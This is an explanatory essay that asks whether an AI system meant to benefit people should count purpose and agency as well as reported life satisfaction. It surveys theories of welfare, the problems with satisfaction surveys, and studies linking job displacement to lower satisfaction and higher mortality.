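# Should AI Acting for Human Benefit Count Purpose and Agency Beyond Reported Satisfaction?

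## The question, three theories of welfare and how welfare is measured

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what makes a life go well, and psychologists and economists now try to measure it. An artificial intelligence (AI) system told to make people better off needs some account of what "better off" means. The easiest account to put into numbers is how satisfied people say they are. It is an open question whether such a system should also count purpose (having and pursuing aims worth pursuing) and agency (being able to shape one's own life by one's own choices, now and in the future).

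A payroll clerk loses her job when her employer closes her department, and the AI system that runs her support scheme can help her in one of two ways. It can pay her full former salary and fill her weeks with things she enjoys, such as outings, good food and company. Or it can pay her somewhat less and open up work that she chooses herself, such as keeping the accounts of a small theatre, with the late evenings and worry that come with it. Suppose the first arrangement gives her more pleasant days and the second gives her a life that she directs. Two people could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about which arrangement makes her better off, because one counts only how her days feel and the other also counts whether she directs them.

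The supposition is plausible. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review of research on people without ordinary paid jobs, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) report that unemployed people's day-to-day mood often holds steady while their satisfaction with life falls.

### Three theories

Most philosophers sort accounts of welfare into hedonism, desire-satisfaction theory and objective-list theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a theorist must answer two questions: which things are good for a person, and what makes them good. Theorists can agree on the first and disagree on the second. If someone wants only pleasant experiences, a hedonist and a desire theorist might both hold that only those experiences are good for her, the hedonist because they are pleasant and the desire theorist because she wants them.

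**Hedonism** is the theory that welfare consists only in pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, how much an experience counts depends on its intensity and duration. The clerk's welfare over a month is then the sum of all her moments, with unpleasant ones counted as negative. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is by its nature worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. Critics have long replied that if quality adds value of its own, pleasantness is no longer the only thing that counts, and Mill's view is no longer hedonism.

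Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. On the sensory view, it is a feeling, like an itch but pleasant. On the attitudinal view, it is the attitude of being pleased about something, whether a sensation or a fact about the world. The philosopher Fred Feldman built a form of hedonism on attitudinal pleasure. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that, on Feldman's account, a sensation becomes a sensory pleasure only because the person having it is pleased, at that moment, that it is occurring. A tired evening with the theatre's books gives the clerk few pleasant sensations, but if she is pleased that she is keeping the theatre solvent, an attitudinal hedonist counts that pleasure towards her welfare.

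Neither kind of hedonist counts purpose or agency as good in itself. On this theory, they matter only when they bring pleasure or prevent misery, so an AI that could produce the same pleasure without them would leave her no worse off. Many people find that hard to accept, and Robert Nozick's imagined "experience machine", a device that supplies any experience one likes, is meant to draw out that reaction.

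According to **desire-satisfaction theory**, welfare consists in getting what one wants, or would want if informed. The desire must actually be fulfilled; feeling satisfied is not enough. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), a person who wants to have climbed Everest does not want merely to believe they climbed it. Economists came to favor the theory partly because people's choices seem to reveal their preferences, whereas pleasure is private and hard to compare between people.

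The simplest version of the desire theory counts all of a person's actual desires. Whether the theatre job or the outings would be better for the clerk depends on which she wants more. Some theorists give priority to "global" desires, which are about the shape of one's whole life. On their view, her wish to earn her own living outweighs any number of wishes to stay in bed. Changing desires are also a problem, since at forty she may want never to stop working and at fifty she may want never to work again. R. M. Hare proposed counting only what a person wants at a given time for that same time, which excludes her past plans for her present self.

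Informed-desire theories address the fact that people want things in ignorance. The clerk may want the theatre job without knowing that the theatre is about to go bankrupt. An informed-desire theorist counts the desires she would have if she knew the relevant facts, grasped them vividly and reasoned without mistakes. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, doubts that this change is needed. Taking the doomed job would satisfy one desire and frustrate many others, so a theory of actual desires can already count it as bad for her overall while allowing that getting what she wanted was good in itself. Heathwood also warns against defining "informed" to include wanting the right things, since that would turn the theory into an objective list in disguise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the clerk would want something only once informed, and does not want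 it now, giving it to her now does not benefit her on a proper desire theory. On that view, an AI could not benefit people just by working out what they would want on reflection and giving it to them, unless they already want it.

On all these versions, purpose and agency are good only for the people who want them. Someone who sincerely prefers to have others look after her loses nothing when they do. A related view, which Heathwood calls the aim achievement theory, comes closer to treating purpose as a separate good, because it counts only success in what a person is trying to do. But it doesn't require the aims to be worth pursuing, so success in counting blades of grass would count too.

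According to **objective-list theory**, some things are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. Knowledge, friendship and achievement are common entries. Some theorists include autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "the informed and reflective living of one's own life for oneself". Purpose and agency can therefore be parts of welfare in their own right, but only if the theorist puts them on the list. If the list contains only pleasure, knowledge and friendship, the fact that the clerk chose her work does not in itself add to her welfare.

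Only some theorists explain what the entries on the list have in common. Perfectionists hold that things are good for people because they perfect human nature. A perfectionist who agrees with Aristotle that reasoning is the characteristic human activity can readily argue that the clerk should be allowed to plan her own life. Other theorists appeal to basic needs, and still others offer only a list and say that its entries have nothing in common except that each makes a life go better. Critics call such a list arbitrary, and its defenders have to justify each entry by considered judgement about cases. This is less of a disadvantage than it sounds, because hedonists and desire theorists also have only such judgements to rely on. On hybrid theories, an item on the list benefits a person only if she likes or wants it, so agency would not benefit a clerk who hates running her own affairs.

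### Constituents, means and indicators

Something can be related to welfare as a part of it, a cause of it or a sign of it. The enjoyment of a good meal is a *constituent* of welfare. Hedonists count it as part of a life going well, and so do most people who list the things that make up welfare. A lottery win is a *means*. In Heathwood's example, it improves a life through what the money pays for, such as college. A survey answer can be an *indicator*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for official statistics, notes in *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) that people's life satisfaction correlates with their later health. A government can therefore treat a fall in reported satisfaction as an early warning of worse health, even though giving a lower answer does not itself make anyone ill.

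Purpose and agency could each play any of these roles. Suppose that people who report a strong sense of purpose live longer. If purpose kept them healthy, it is a means to welfare. If good health left them able to pursue things, purpose is an indicator of welfare. Neither finding would show that purpose is a constituent of welfare, and finding no link with health would not show that it isn't one. We can learn a lot from data about what purpose does for people, but we need a different kind of argument to decide whether it is good in itself.

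### What researchers measure

The survey questions in the table follow the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), which gives statistical offices standard wordings. The physical health, mental ability and mortality measures are among those Chan and colleagues found in research on work. The last column is a judgement about fit.

| Measure | What researchers ask or record | Nearest theory |
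|---|---|---|
| Mood | How happy, worried, calm or sad a person felt yesterday, each from 0 to 10 | Hedonism |
| Life satisfaction | Satisfaction with life as a whole these days, from 0 to 10 | Desire-satisfaction theory, in its global form |
| Sense of purpose | How worthwhile the person feels their activities are, from 0 to 10 | Objective lists that include purpose |
| Reported autonomy | Agreement, from 0 to 10, that one can do what one really wants and values | Objective lists that include agency; also desire-satisfaction theory |
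| Mental health | Symptoms over the past two weeks; diagnoses | Hedonism; lists that include health |
| Physical health | Diagnoses, bodily functioning, hospital stays | Lists that include health |
| Mental ability | Tests of word recall, verbal fluency and memory for digits | Lists that include knowledge; perfectionism |
| Mortality | Deaths over a set period | None in particular |

Mood is the measure closest to the hedonist theory of welfare, and the most awkward to collect. Statisticians subtract a person's average rating for negative feelings from their average for positive ones, which gives a balance between −10 and +10. The questions ask about yesterday, which may have been unusual for any one person, so the OECD advises against using them in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. Diaries in which people rate each of the day's activities from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant)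 do better. Mental health questionnaires cover some of the same feelings but measure how persistent they are. The PHQ-4, for instance, has four questions about anxiety and low mood over two weeks and gives a score from 0 to 12, with 9 or more counting as severe distress.

Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. The standard question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", and interviewers want a considered answer rather than a report of current mood. The Happier Lives Institute pairs life satisfaction with global desire theory because it thinks people are satisfied with their lives to the extent that those lives meet their overall desires for them. Other philosophers treat life satisfaction as a separate theory of welfare.

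In *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021) tried to find out how much the choice of measure matters in practice by matching a questionnaire to each kind of theory. They treated life satisfaction as a view of its own and split objective lists into two scales, one for flourishing, with items such as having realised one's creative or intellectual potential, and one for wealth, beauty, sex and status. They wrote a new measure for desire satisfaction, in which people named the six things they most wanted in life and rated from 1 to 7 how far they were getting each. Three online samples of 504, 303 and 406 people, mostly from Britain and the United States, filled in the questionnaires, though one sample did not get the desire measure.

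The researchers then computed correlations, where 1 would mean that two measures line people up identically and 0 that knowing one score is no help in predicting the other. Questionnaires contain random error, which drags correlations down, so they corrected for it. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

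After correction, mood and life satisfaction correlated at 0.79, life satisfaction and desire fulfilment at 0.77, and mood and flourishing at 0.62. The lowest correlation among the five measures was 0.50, between mood and the scale for wealth, beauty, sex and status. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, about 62% for mood and life satisfaction and 25% for the lowest pair. A person who does well on one measure therefore usually does well on the others, but many exceptions are possible. Margolis and colleagues imagine two, a self-punishing monk who is wholly satisfied with an unpleasant life and a much-loved genius who feels she has fallen painfully short.

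These figures probably overstate the agreement. All the measures were self-reports, even those of supposedly objective goods, and a cheerful respondent may rate everything highly. The figures also compare different people at one time, so we can't learn from them whether mood and satisfaction change together when someone loses a job, which is what matters for the clerk.

Each measure differs from the theory it fits best. A hedonist cares about every moment of a life, but a survey covers only the previous day. Mood scales may also miss attitudinal pleasure, such as the clerk's being pleased, late at night, that the books balance. A desire theorist cares whether desires have in fact come true, but people can be satisfied because they are mistaken about that, as when someone wrongly believes her spouse is faithful. The OECD's purpose question leaves each respondent to decide what is worthwhile,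 so a high score shows a *sense* of purpose, which someone devoted to a worthless aim can have in full. On the autonomy question, people who have limited their wants to what they can get can truthfully agree that they do what they want.

In *The challenge of measuring well-being as philosophers conceive of it*, Baril is fairly hopeful and proposes that existing psychological scales can measure this kind of well-being. Margolis and colleagues are warier about one popular instrument, the Psychological Well-Being Scale. It includes purpose and autonomy but mixes them with items about feeling worn down or being pleased with one's life story, so a high total score does not show which kind of good a person has.

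Measuring welfare by mortality has the great advantage of not relying on people's survey answers, but it does not show how good the extra years of life are. A hedonist welcomes a longer life if the added moments are pleasant on balance, and a desire theorist welcomes it if the person wants to live or has plans that need the time.

### Reading the numbers

A standard deviation (SD) is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the population average. If life satisfaction has an SD of 2 points on the 0-to-10 scale, an effect of 0.25 SD is half a point. Researchers can use SDs to compare a change in life satisfaction with a change on a depression scale that has a different range.

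In a natural experiment, chance or a rule, rather than the choices of the people studied, determines who experiences an event. When a whole firm closes, healthy and sick workers both lose their jobs, so if they later fare worse than similar workers elsewhere, prior illness is unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers use lottery draws and differences in retirement rules between countries in the same way.

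A mortality ratio is the death rate in one group divided by the death rate in a comparison group. Chan and colleagues cite a Danish study of plant closures that found mortality 79% higher in the year of displacement (losing a job because the employer closes or cuts staff), a ratio of 1.79. If 2 in 1,000 comparable workers died that year, the ratio would imply about 3.6 deaths per 1,000 displaced workers, so the absolute risk can be small even when the ratio is large.

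### What welfare is, what to measure and what to aim at

Discussions of AI and well-being often conflate three questions: what welfare is, what to measure, and what target to give an AI (the quantity that developers train or instruct it to increase). Answering one does not answer the others.

A hedonist, for example, need not tell the AI to maximise the clerk's mood, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people absorbed in something else (the paradox of hedonism). The hedonist might instead have the AI protect the clerk's choice of work and leave her moods alone. A list theorist who prizes worthwhile achievement may still collect life satisfaction, because the question takes seconds to ask and no survey item can establish whether an aim is worth pursuing. Someone who thinks agency is no part of welfare can still forbid an AI to override people's choices. The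 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications, so a person can hold demanding views about what is good for others and also hold that nobody may force it on them. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of arguing that, because an AI ought to respect the clerk's choices, having choices must be part of what makes her life go well.

By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, so an AI developer who wants a ready-made target will find that measure first. But the OECD treats life satisfaction, mood and the sense that life is worthwhile as separate components of subjective well-being. It also treats subjective well-being as only one component of well-being, alongside income, health, knowledge, safety and social connections.

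## What an answer about life satisfaction records

When an interviewer asks the payroll clerk how satisfied she is with her life as a whole these days, she answers 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. To answer, she has to think of some parts of her life, judge them against a standard and turn that judgment into a number. People rarely refuse to do this. The philosopher Michael Plant cites response rates of 96 to 99% in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (2025). But these steps can go differently on another day or in another person, so the number can differ even when the life is the same.

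### From a life to a number

The clerk answers from what comes to mind. She may or may not count her children's troubles as part of "life as a whole", and she may take "these days" to mean this week or this decade. If the interviewer calls on the day her daughter graduates, she may think mostly of her family and say 8. If she thinks only of the present month, she may still say 6 after losing a pension due in fifteen years. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2023) asked people which parts of life and what stretch of time they had been thinking of when they answered, and whether they had counted other people's well-being. People's reports differed from what researchers assume, and also varied by social group and question wording. Kimball, a co-author, complains that some researchers treat the answers as a measure of well-being at the moment, while others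 treat the same answers as a measure of well-being over a lifetime. Encouragingly, small changes in wording moved people towards the reading the researchers wanted.

The clerk then needs a standard for judging her life. The philosopher Daniel Haybron, whom Plant quotes, doubts that most people have a settled way of adding up the good and bad in their lives, so he thinks the total is bound to be partly arbitrary. He also thinks the word "satisfied" invites people to ask whether life is good enough rather than how good it is. Suppose the clerk gives up hoping for a promotion. Her number may rise although her job hasn't changed. If she gets the promotion and immediately starts wanting the next one, her number may stay the same although her job has improved. Plant replies that people can evidently grade their satisfaction, since workers who report more dissatisfaction with their jobs are more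 likely to leave them later. That is good evidence that such answers contain information, but it doesn't show which standard people used.

People often judge their lives by comparing themselves with others. A clerk who lost her job along with forty colleagues may compare herself with them and feel she has done well. If everyone's pay rises by a tenth, a worker can buy more but may still report the same life satisfaction. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked students to choose between earning more in absolute terms and earning more relative to others. Of the students who expected the two options to differ in happiness, 14% thought the higher relative income would make them happier but said they would choose the higher absolute income. Only 2% did the reverse. So at least some people expect comparisons to affect their happiness but don't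 want to base their choices on them.

Finally she has to pick a number. Two people who are equally satisfied can say 7 and 9. A simple way to write this is

answer = shift + stretch × satisfaction,

where the shift is a person's habit of answering high or low and the stretch is how far apart she puts her good and bad verdicts. If either changes, her answer can change while her satisfaction stays the same. Some people don't use the whole scale at all. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied respondents who keep to a few focal values, such as 0, 5 and 10, and found that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this. This distorts the results. Earlier researchers had found, oddly, that education adds little to life satisfaction or even lowers it once they adjust for income, and Barrington-Leigh traces part of that puzzle to focal answers. For the same reason, he argues, researchers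 have underestimated how much extra income adds to satisfaction.

### Comparing one person's 7 with another's

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked about 3,350 online workers "calibration questions", which have the same objective answer for everyone. If one person rates the same thing 6 and another rates it 8, the gap comes from how they use the scale. The researchers found large gaps that correlated with demographic characteristics. Averaging over a large group mostly cancels random differences in scale use, but these differences are not random, so a gap in average satisfaction between two social groups may partly reflect how each group uses the scale. Researchers can use calibration answers to adjust for this, but most existing surveys did not include such questions.

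The steps on the scale may also be unequal. Researchers who average the answers assume that going from 3 to 4 is as large a gain as going from 8 to 9. Suppose everyone in one town answers 5, while in another town half answer 3 and half answer 8. The second town has the higher average, 5.5. But suppose the steps at the low end of the scale are larger, so that an answer of 3 corresponds to a true satisfaction of 1, while 5 and 8 are accurate. The second town's true average is then 4.5, which is lower than the first town's 5.

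An influential 2004 study found that it made little difference whether researchers treated the answers as true quantities or only as a ranking, so economists long thought they had dealt with this worry. Fabian and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual statistical methods for the two approaches rest on closely related assumptions, which makes the agreement between them less reassuring than it seemed.

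*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) has the most useful evidence on how much this matters. In its experiments, people's use of such scales departed only mildly from equal steps. The paper then replicated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers in leading economics journals and checked how such departures would affect them. The direction of the effects hardly ever changed, but their relative sizes did. So we can be fairly confident in a finding that something lowers life satisfaction, but much less confident that it lowers it as much as losing a particular sum of money, which is what anyone deciding the clerk's compensation needs to know.

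### Adaptation and changes of scale

Comparing one person's answers over time avoids some of these difficulties, because the way someone answers probably varies less over time than it does between people, though it can still change. Suppose the clerk answers 7 before her department closes, 4 a few months later, and 7 again two years on. At least three things could explain this pattern.

| By the second year | Her circumstances | Her satisfaction | Her answer |
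|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery: she has found equally good work | As good as before | As high as before | 7 |
| Adaptation: she has got used to worse work | Still worse | As high as before | 7 |
| Change of scale: she now calls a lower level "7" | Still worse | Still lower | 7 |

*Adaptation* is a return towards the earlier level of satisfaction or mood after a change, while the change itself persists. It can follow good events as well as bad ones, and researchers often test for it in lottery winners. When someone adapts after a bad event, her state of mind recovers, but if only her use of the scale changes, her answers improve without any such recovery. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask her the same calibration question before and after the closure. If she rates an unchanged case higher than she used to, her use of the scale has changed. They could also check whether her mood and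 behaviour recovered along with her answers, although this is weaker evidence, because mood can recover when satisfaction does not.

The same ambiguity affects national figures. Average reported well-being in the United States has stayed roughly flat for decades while incomes grew. Americans may have adapted to being richer, compared themselves with richer neighbours, come to require a better life before answering 7, or gained less from the money than economists supposed.

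### Is welfare just satisfaction with one's life?

On the *life satisfaction theory* of welfare, how well the clerk's life goes for her consists in how well she judges it to be going, so it is a mistake to separate the two, as we have so far. If she has adapted to worse work and is as satisfied as before, she is as well off as before. If her rating has recovered only because she now uses the scale differently, she is still worse off, because her actual judgement has not recovered.

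The theory is attractive because it treats each person's own point of view as authoritative about whether her life goes well, which is what L. W. Sumner, its leading defender, wanted. The judgement itself has to matter, because if satisfaction counted only for feeling good, every other good feeling would count too, and the theory would become hedonism. The Happier Lives Institute pairs life satisfaction with global desires, and Plant goes further, arguing that the two theories are indistinguishable.

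Plant thinks two objections defeat both versions. One is that welfare becomes whimsical. You might decide one day that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have, and the next day that all that matters is being King of England, which you are not. On the life satisfaction theory, your life would go from the best possible to the worst overnight, though only your opinion had changed. Worse, you could have a perfect life simply by adopting a standard you already meet, without finding a better job or falling in love.

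Sumner's own theory offers some protection because it counts a person's satisfaction only if it is authentic, meaning that she is properly informed and nobody manipulated her into it. Plant accepts that someone who believes in personal authority can impose such conditions, but he points out that they restrict how people judge while still letting them judge by any standard. A well-informed, unmanipulated person could still conclude that her life is going very well because Paris is the capital of France.

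I think a better reply for the theory is to require that the judgement be sincere. People can't simply choose their convictions about what matters, so the short cut mostly disappears. Plant answers with the case of a gay man from a deeply religious family who cannot shake the belief that his relationships are wrong, though he would like to. If his sincere judgement decides the matter, his life is going badly. Plant also asks in what sense the man is the authority if he has no control over that judgement. This last step seems too quick, because a patient can be the authority on whether her tooth hurts without controlling whether it does. But the case remains uncomfortable for the theory, because it is natural to say that the man's life may be going better than he is able to believe.

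Plant's other objection is that life satisfaction theory leaves too few beings with any welfare. Babies and dogs can suffer, but they presumably never form a view of their lives as a whole, so the theory implies that setting a dog on fire does not make him worse off. Sumner says that the capacity for enjoyment and suffering is enough to qualify. Plant replies that this capacity gives a dog attitudes to parts of his life, not to the whole. It also doesn't help to ask what the dog would think if he could assess his life, because that would be the opinion of a different, cleverer animal. The same hypothetical question could be asked about things with no mind, such as Mount Everest.

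The most promising solution is a hybrid theory, on which pleasant experience is good for every sentient being and satisfaction is an additional good for those who can judge their lives. Plant objects that this gives up the idea that each person decides what is good for her. He is right, but someone who likes the hybrid for its results may not mind. She still has to accept that satisfaction is only part of welfare, so a life satisfaction score can't measure all of it, even for adults. Plant, who leans towards hedonism, recommends using the scores for now while looking for a better measure.

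### What people choose when satisfaction is not all that is at stake

Researchers can test whether people treat satisfaction as all they want by asking if they would give some of it up. Benjamin and colleagues put hypothetical choices, including one between absolute and relative income, to 1,066 patients in a Denver waiting room, a national sample of 1,000 American adults and 633 students at Cornell University. In another choice, one job pays $80,000 and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep, and the other pays $140,000 and allows about 6. The researchers asked people which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

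People's choices matched their answers about which option would make them happier or more satisfied 83% of the time. They matched most often when the question was about life satisfaction. Among the Denver patients, the two answers differed in 11% of cases for life satisfaction and 17% for happiness. The differences tended to go in one direction. In the Denver version of the sleep question, 12% thought they would be happier with more sleep but chose the money, while 1% did the opposite.

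To see what else influenced the choices, the researchers had the students compare the options on eleven further points, including purpose, control over their lives and their family's happiness. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, the other eleven together for 21%, and all twelve for 41%. When all twelve were analysed together, a one-point advantage in happiness on a seven-point scale was associated with a shift of 0.46 points towards that option on the six-point choice scale. The shift was 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Happiness was by far the strongest influence, but purpose and control also had some influence of their own, even after the researchers corrected for random error in the answers.

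The gap was widest in decisions like those the students considered important. When they had to choose between following a passion and a more practical career, 38% of those who expected a difference in happiness chose the option they thought would make them less happy. Nearly all of them chose the practical career, so few were giving up happiness for a calling. Purpose did count in this decision, but so did family happiness and status.

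In a pilot question, the researchers asked people to choose between a world with the expanded freedoms that women have gained and a world without them. Among those who chose the world in which they expected to be less happy, more chose the one with the freedoms. That looks like a preference for agency over happiness, though some may have chosen the freedoms for reasons of justice.

In a larger survey, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tried to weight a much longer list of 136 aspects of well-being, which they collected from philosophy, psychology and economics. They had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that differed on two to six of these aspects. A computer picked the aspects at random, so the researchers could estimate how strongly each one affected people's choices. Here are some of the results for choices about people's own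 lives. A weight of 1 would mean that the largest possible difference in that aspect moved a person from one end of the choice scale to the other.

| Aspect of one's own life | Rank among 108 | Weight, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of oneself and one's family | 1 | 0.46 |
| Health | 3 | |
| Being a good person and living by one's values | 4 | 0.40 |
| Having options and the freedom to choose among them | 9 | |
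| A life that is meaningful and has value | 10 | 0.32 |
| Life satisfaction | 11 | |
| Feeling that what one does is worthwhile | 20 | 0.28 |
| How much of the time one feels happy | 31 | |

Life satisfaction came below meaning and freedom. If people regarded it as the summary of everything they want for themselves, we might expect it to come above them, since they would be two of its ingredients. But the difference in weight is small, and someone asked to trade satisfaction against meaning may take "satisfaction" to mean whatever is left once meaning is set aside. Rankings also differed between groups. A sense of purpose ranked 9th among people who regularly attended religious services and 72nd among the rest, and freedom of choice ranked 5th among people over 45 and 35th among younger people. When the same respondents voted on policies for the whole nation, freedom of choice rose to first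 place among these personal aspects.

The researchers suspect that respondents reported the preferences they would like to have, which is a reason to discount these rankings somewhat. Power over others, social status and high relative income came last, with weights around zero or below, although plenty of other research suggests that people care a good deal about their standing. If the researchers are right, freedom and meaning may rank high partly because they sound admirable. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* defends such preferences as a guide to welfare, but they are not a forecast of what people will do.

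Choosing can also change what a person wants from the outcome. In an example from *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, a woman called Norma would be happiest if someone else gave her all of a sum of money. If she has to divide it herself, she feels responsible and splits it equally. A planner who copied her choice would give her half and misjudge what she wanted. And people who accept less satisfaction for their family's sake, or to do what is right, may be knowingly making their own lives worse. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people care about more than satisfaction, but weaker evidence that everything else they care about is part of their welfare.

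### Satisfaction-years

Even a perfect satisfaction score would leave out how long the satisfaction lasts. A simple remedy is to count *satisfaction-years*:

satisfaction-years = average satisfaction × years lived.

If the clerk lives another 40 years at an average of 7, she has 280 satisfaction-years ahead of her. If losing her job cuts her remaining life to 35 years at the same average, she has 245. Any interviewer who reaches her during those 35 years will record a 7, which doesn't show the five lost years.

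A population's average life satisfaction can rise because unhappy people have died. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people answer 7 and 100 answer 3, for an average of 6.6. If the 100 unhappy people die, the average among the survivors rises to 7.0, but the population's total over the following year falls from 6,600 satisfaction-years to 6,300. Someone who looked only at the average would mistake this loss for an improvement. To avoid this, researchers have to follow everyone who was there at the start, link their answers to death records and count the years that the dead would otherwise have lived.

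The calculation has to assume which answer marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, because the survey question doesn't specify this. Multiplying years by the raw score puts this neutral point at 0, so every extra year with a score above 0 counts as a gain. On that assumption, 42 years at 6 (252) are better than 30 years at 8 (240). If the neutral point is 2, each score must be reduced by 2 before multiplying, and the shorter life is better, by 180 to 168.

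## What losing a job does to mood, satisfaction and length of life

In the last example, losing her job shortened the payroll clerk's life by five years, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. Researchers in several countries have linked employment records to death registers to estimate the real figure. For men who lose long-held jobs, it is probably nearer one year than five, and for women several studies find no loss. Job loss also makes people much less satisfied with their lives, but it seems to have little effect on how pleasant their days are on average.

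### Separating job loss from the illness that can cause it

Unemployed people die younger than people in work, partly because ill people are more likely to lose their jobs. A man who drinks heavily is more likely to lose his job and to die early, even if losing the job does him no harm. Junna, Moustgaard and colleagues (2020), in *The association between unemployment and mortality*, examined this using Finnish registers covering 275,738 people. They compared people who became unemployed from stable workplaces, from shrinking ones and from ones that closed. When a stable workplace lets one person go, that person's health or conduct may well be the reason, whereas a closure puts everyone out of work. They concluded that these existing differences between people explain part of the excess mortality among the unemployed, though unemployment may still cause deaths from alcohol and drugs and, among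 men, from accidents and violence.

Mass layoffs are more common than closures and give researchers larger samples, but a firm that dismisses a third of its staff still chooses whom to dismiss. If it picks the least productive workers, it may also be picking the least healthy. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, faced this problem in Pennsylvania, where the recession of the early 1980s hit the steel industry hard. They studied men who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, in firms with at least 50 staff. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's workforce in the following year was at least 30% below its peak. They searched federal records for deaths anywhere in the United States up to 2006.

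Sullivan and von Wachter allowed for differences in how much the men had earned before the layoffs and how steadily, since a worker in failing health often has falling or irregular pay. They also compared the whole workforce of shrinking firms, including the men who kept their jobs, with the workforce of other firms. This comparison gave consistent results, and it can't be distorted by a firm's choice of whom to dismiss. Because a man who dies while his firm is shrinking looks the same in payroll records as one who lost his job, they dropped everyone who died in the year of the layoff. This probably makes their estimate too low, because the risk of death is greatest soon after the job ends.

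### How much sooner displaced men die

In the year after they lost their jobs, the Pennsylvanian men died at a rate 50 to 100% higher than expected. About 4 in 1,000 men in the sample died in a typical year of the late 1980s and early 1990s, so that increase means roughly 2 to 4 extra deaths per 1,000. The excess shrank with time but was still 10 to 15% after twenty years. If the excess lasted for life, men who lost their jobs at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men who lost their jobs near retirement age showed little effect, perhaps because they could draw pensions and had fewer years of earnings to lose.

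Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an unusually bad place to lose a job, and Sullivan and von Wachter accept that their figures may overstate the average harm. Denmark is a useful comparison because it has a generous welfare state. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) compares 33,070 men whose plants closed between 1986 and 2002 with a much larger group whose plants did not. All of them worked full time in the private sector and had been in steady work.

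To make the groups comparable, Browning and Heinesen first estimated each man's probability, *p*, of working at a plant about to close, given his health, work history and other characteristics. They then weighted each man in the comparison group by

weight = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

A man in the comparison group with a 20% probability of displacement gets a weight of 0.25, and one with a 5% probability gets about 0.05. Men who resemble the displaced workers therefore count for more, and the group's weighted outcomes show what would probably have happened to the displaced men if their plants had stayed open.

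The 79% rise in first-year mortality mentioned earlier comes from the published version of this study, and Chan and colleagues give its twenty-year figure as 11%. The 2011 version has slightly different figures, 84% and 10%, and makes clear that the twenty-year figure compares all deaths over the period, not just those in the twentieth year. If job loss merely hastened the deaths of men who would have died a few years later anyway, the two groups' total deaths would soon be equal, but they still differed after twenty years.

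The causes of death are mostly those one would expect from stress and heavy drinking. Displaced Danish men died more often from circulatory disease, and they more often died or went to hospital because of alcohol, mental illness and traffic accidents. Suicides and suicide attempts rose sharply in the first three years. The researchers found no effect on cancer, which they had not expected to respond quickly because it takes longer to develop.

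*Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement* (Zellers, Azzi and colleagues, 2025) followed 590,823 Finnish private-sector employees for long enough to look for slower diseases. About 114,000 of them lost their jobs through closures or mass layoffs in the recession of the early 1990s. The hazard ratio, which here compares their death rate with that of other employees of the same age, was 1.17 up to 2000 and 1.09 over the whole period to 2020. Deaths from suicide, violence, accidents and alcohol were higher throughout, while deaths from cancer and ischaemic heart disease were higher only in the longer follow-ups.

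Zellers and colleagues also looked at causes of death that job loss should not affect, to check whether the displaced were already less healthy before the layoffs. Displaced people did not die more often of dementia or endocrine disease, but they did die more often of infectious and respiratory diseases. Later smoking or poverty could explain that, but so could differences that existed before the layoffs, which is a reason to treat the long-run 9% with some caution.

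### Studies that find less

The results vary a good deal between countries and periods. An earlier Finnish study by Martikainen and colleagues, which Sullivan and von Wachter cite, found no excess mortality after displacement. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) found that Swedish men's mortality rose by 44% in the four years after their workplaces closed, but found no effect after that. *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes* (Browning, Dano and Heinesen, 2006) found that displacement in Denmark did not cause hospitalization for stress-related disease, and calculated that its sample was large enough to detect even a small effect.

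Two of those three researchers later found the higher Danish mortality, in a study that had far more data, included only workers with a strong attachment to the labour market and counted only job losses from closures. Like the earlier study, it found no increase in hospital stays for circulatory disease, but it did find more deaths from it. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest, though it is still odd that more displaced men died of circulatory disease when no more of them were hospitalised for it.

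Studies also disagree about older workers. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, a Dutch study of older men with steady careers, found that a firm's closure raised their probability of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the small effect near retirement age in Pennsylvania. *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality* (Song and Lim, 2020) studied China, where the government closed or shrank many state enterprises. It found a mortality hazard ratio of 1.50 overall and 2.52 for people who lost their jobs in their thirties. The sample had only 3,494 workers, so these estimates are much less certain than the Nordic ones.

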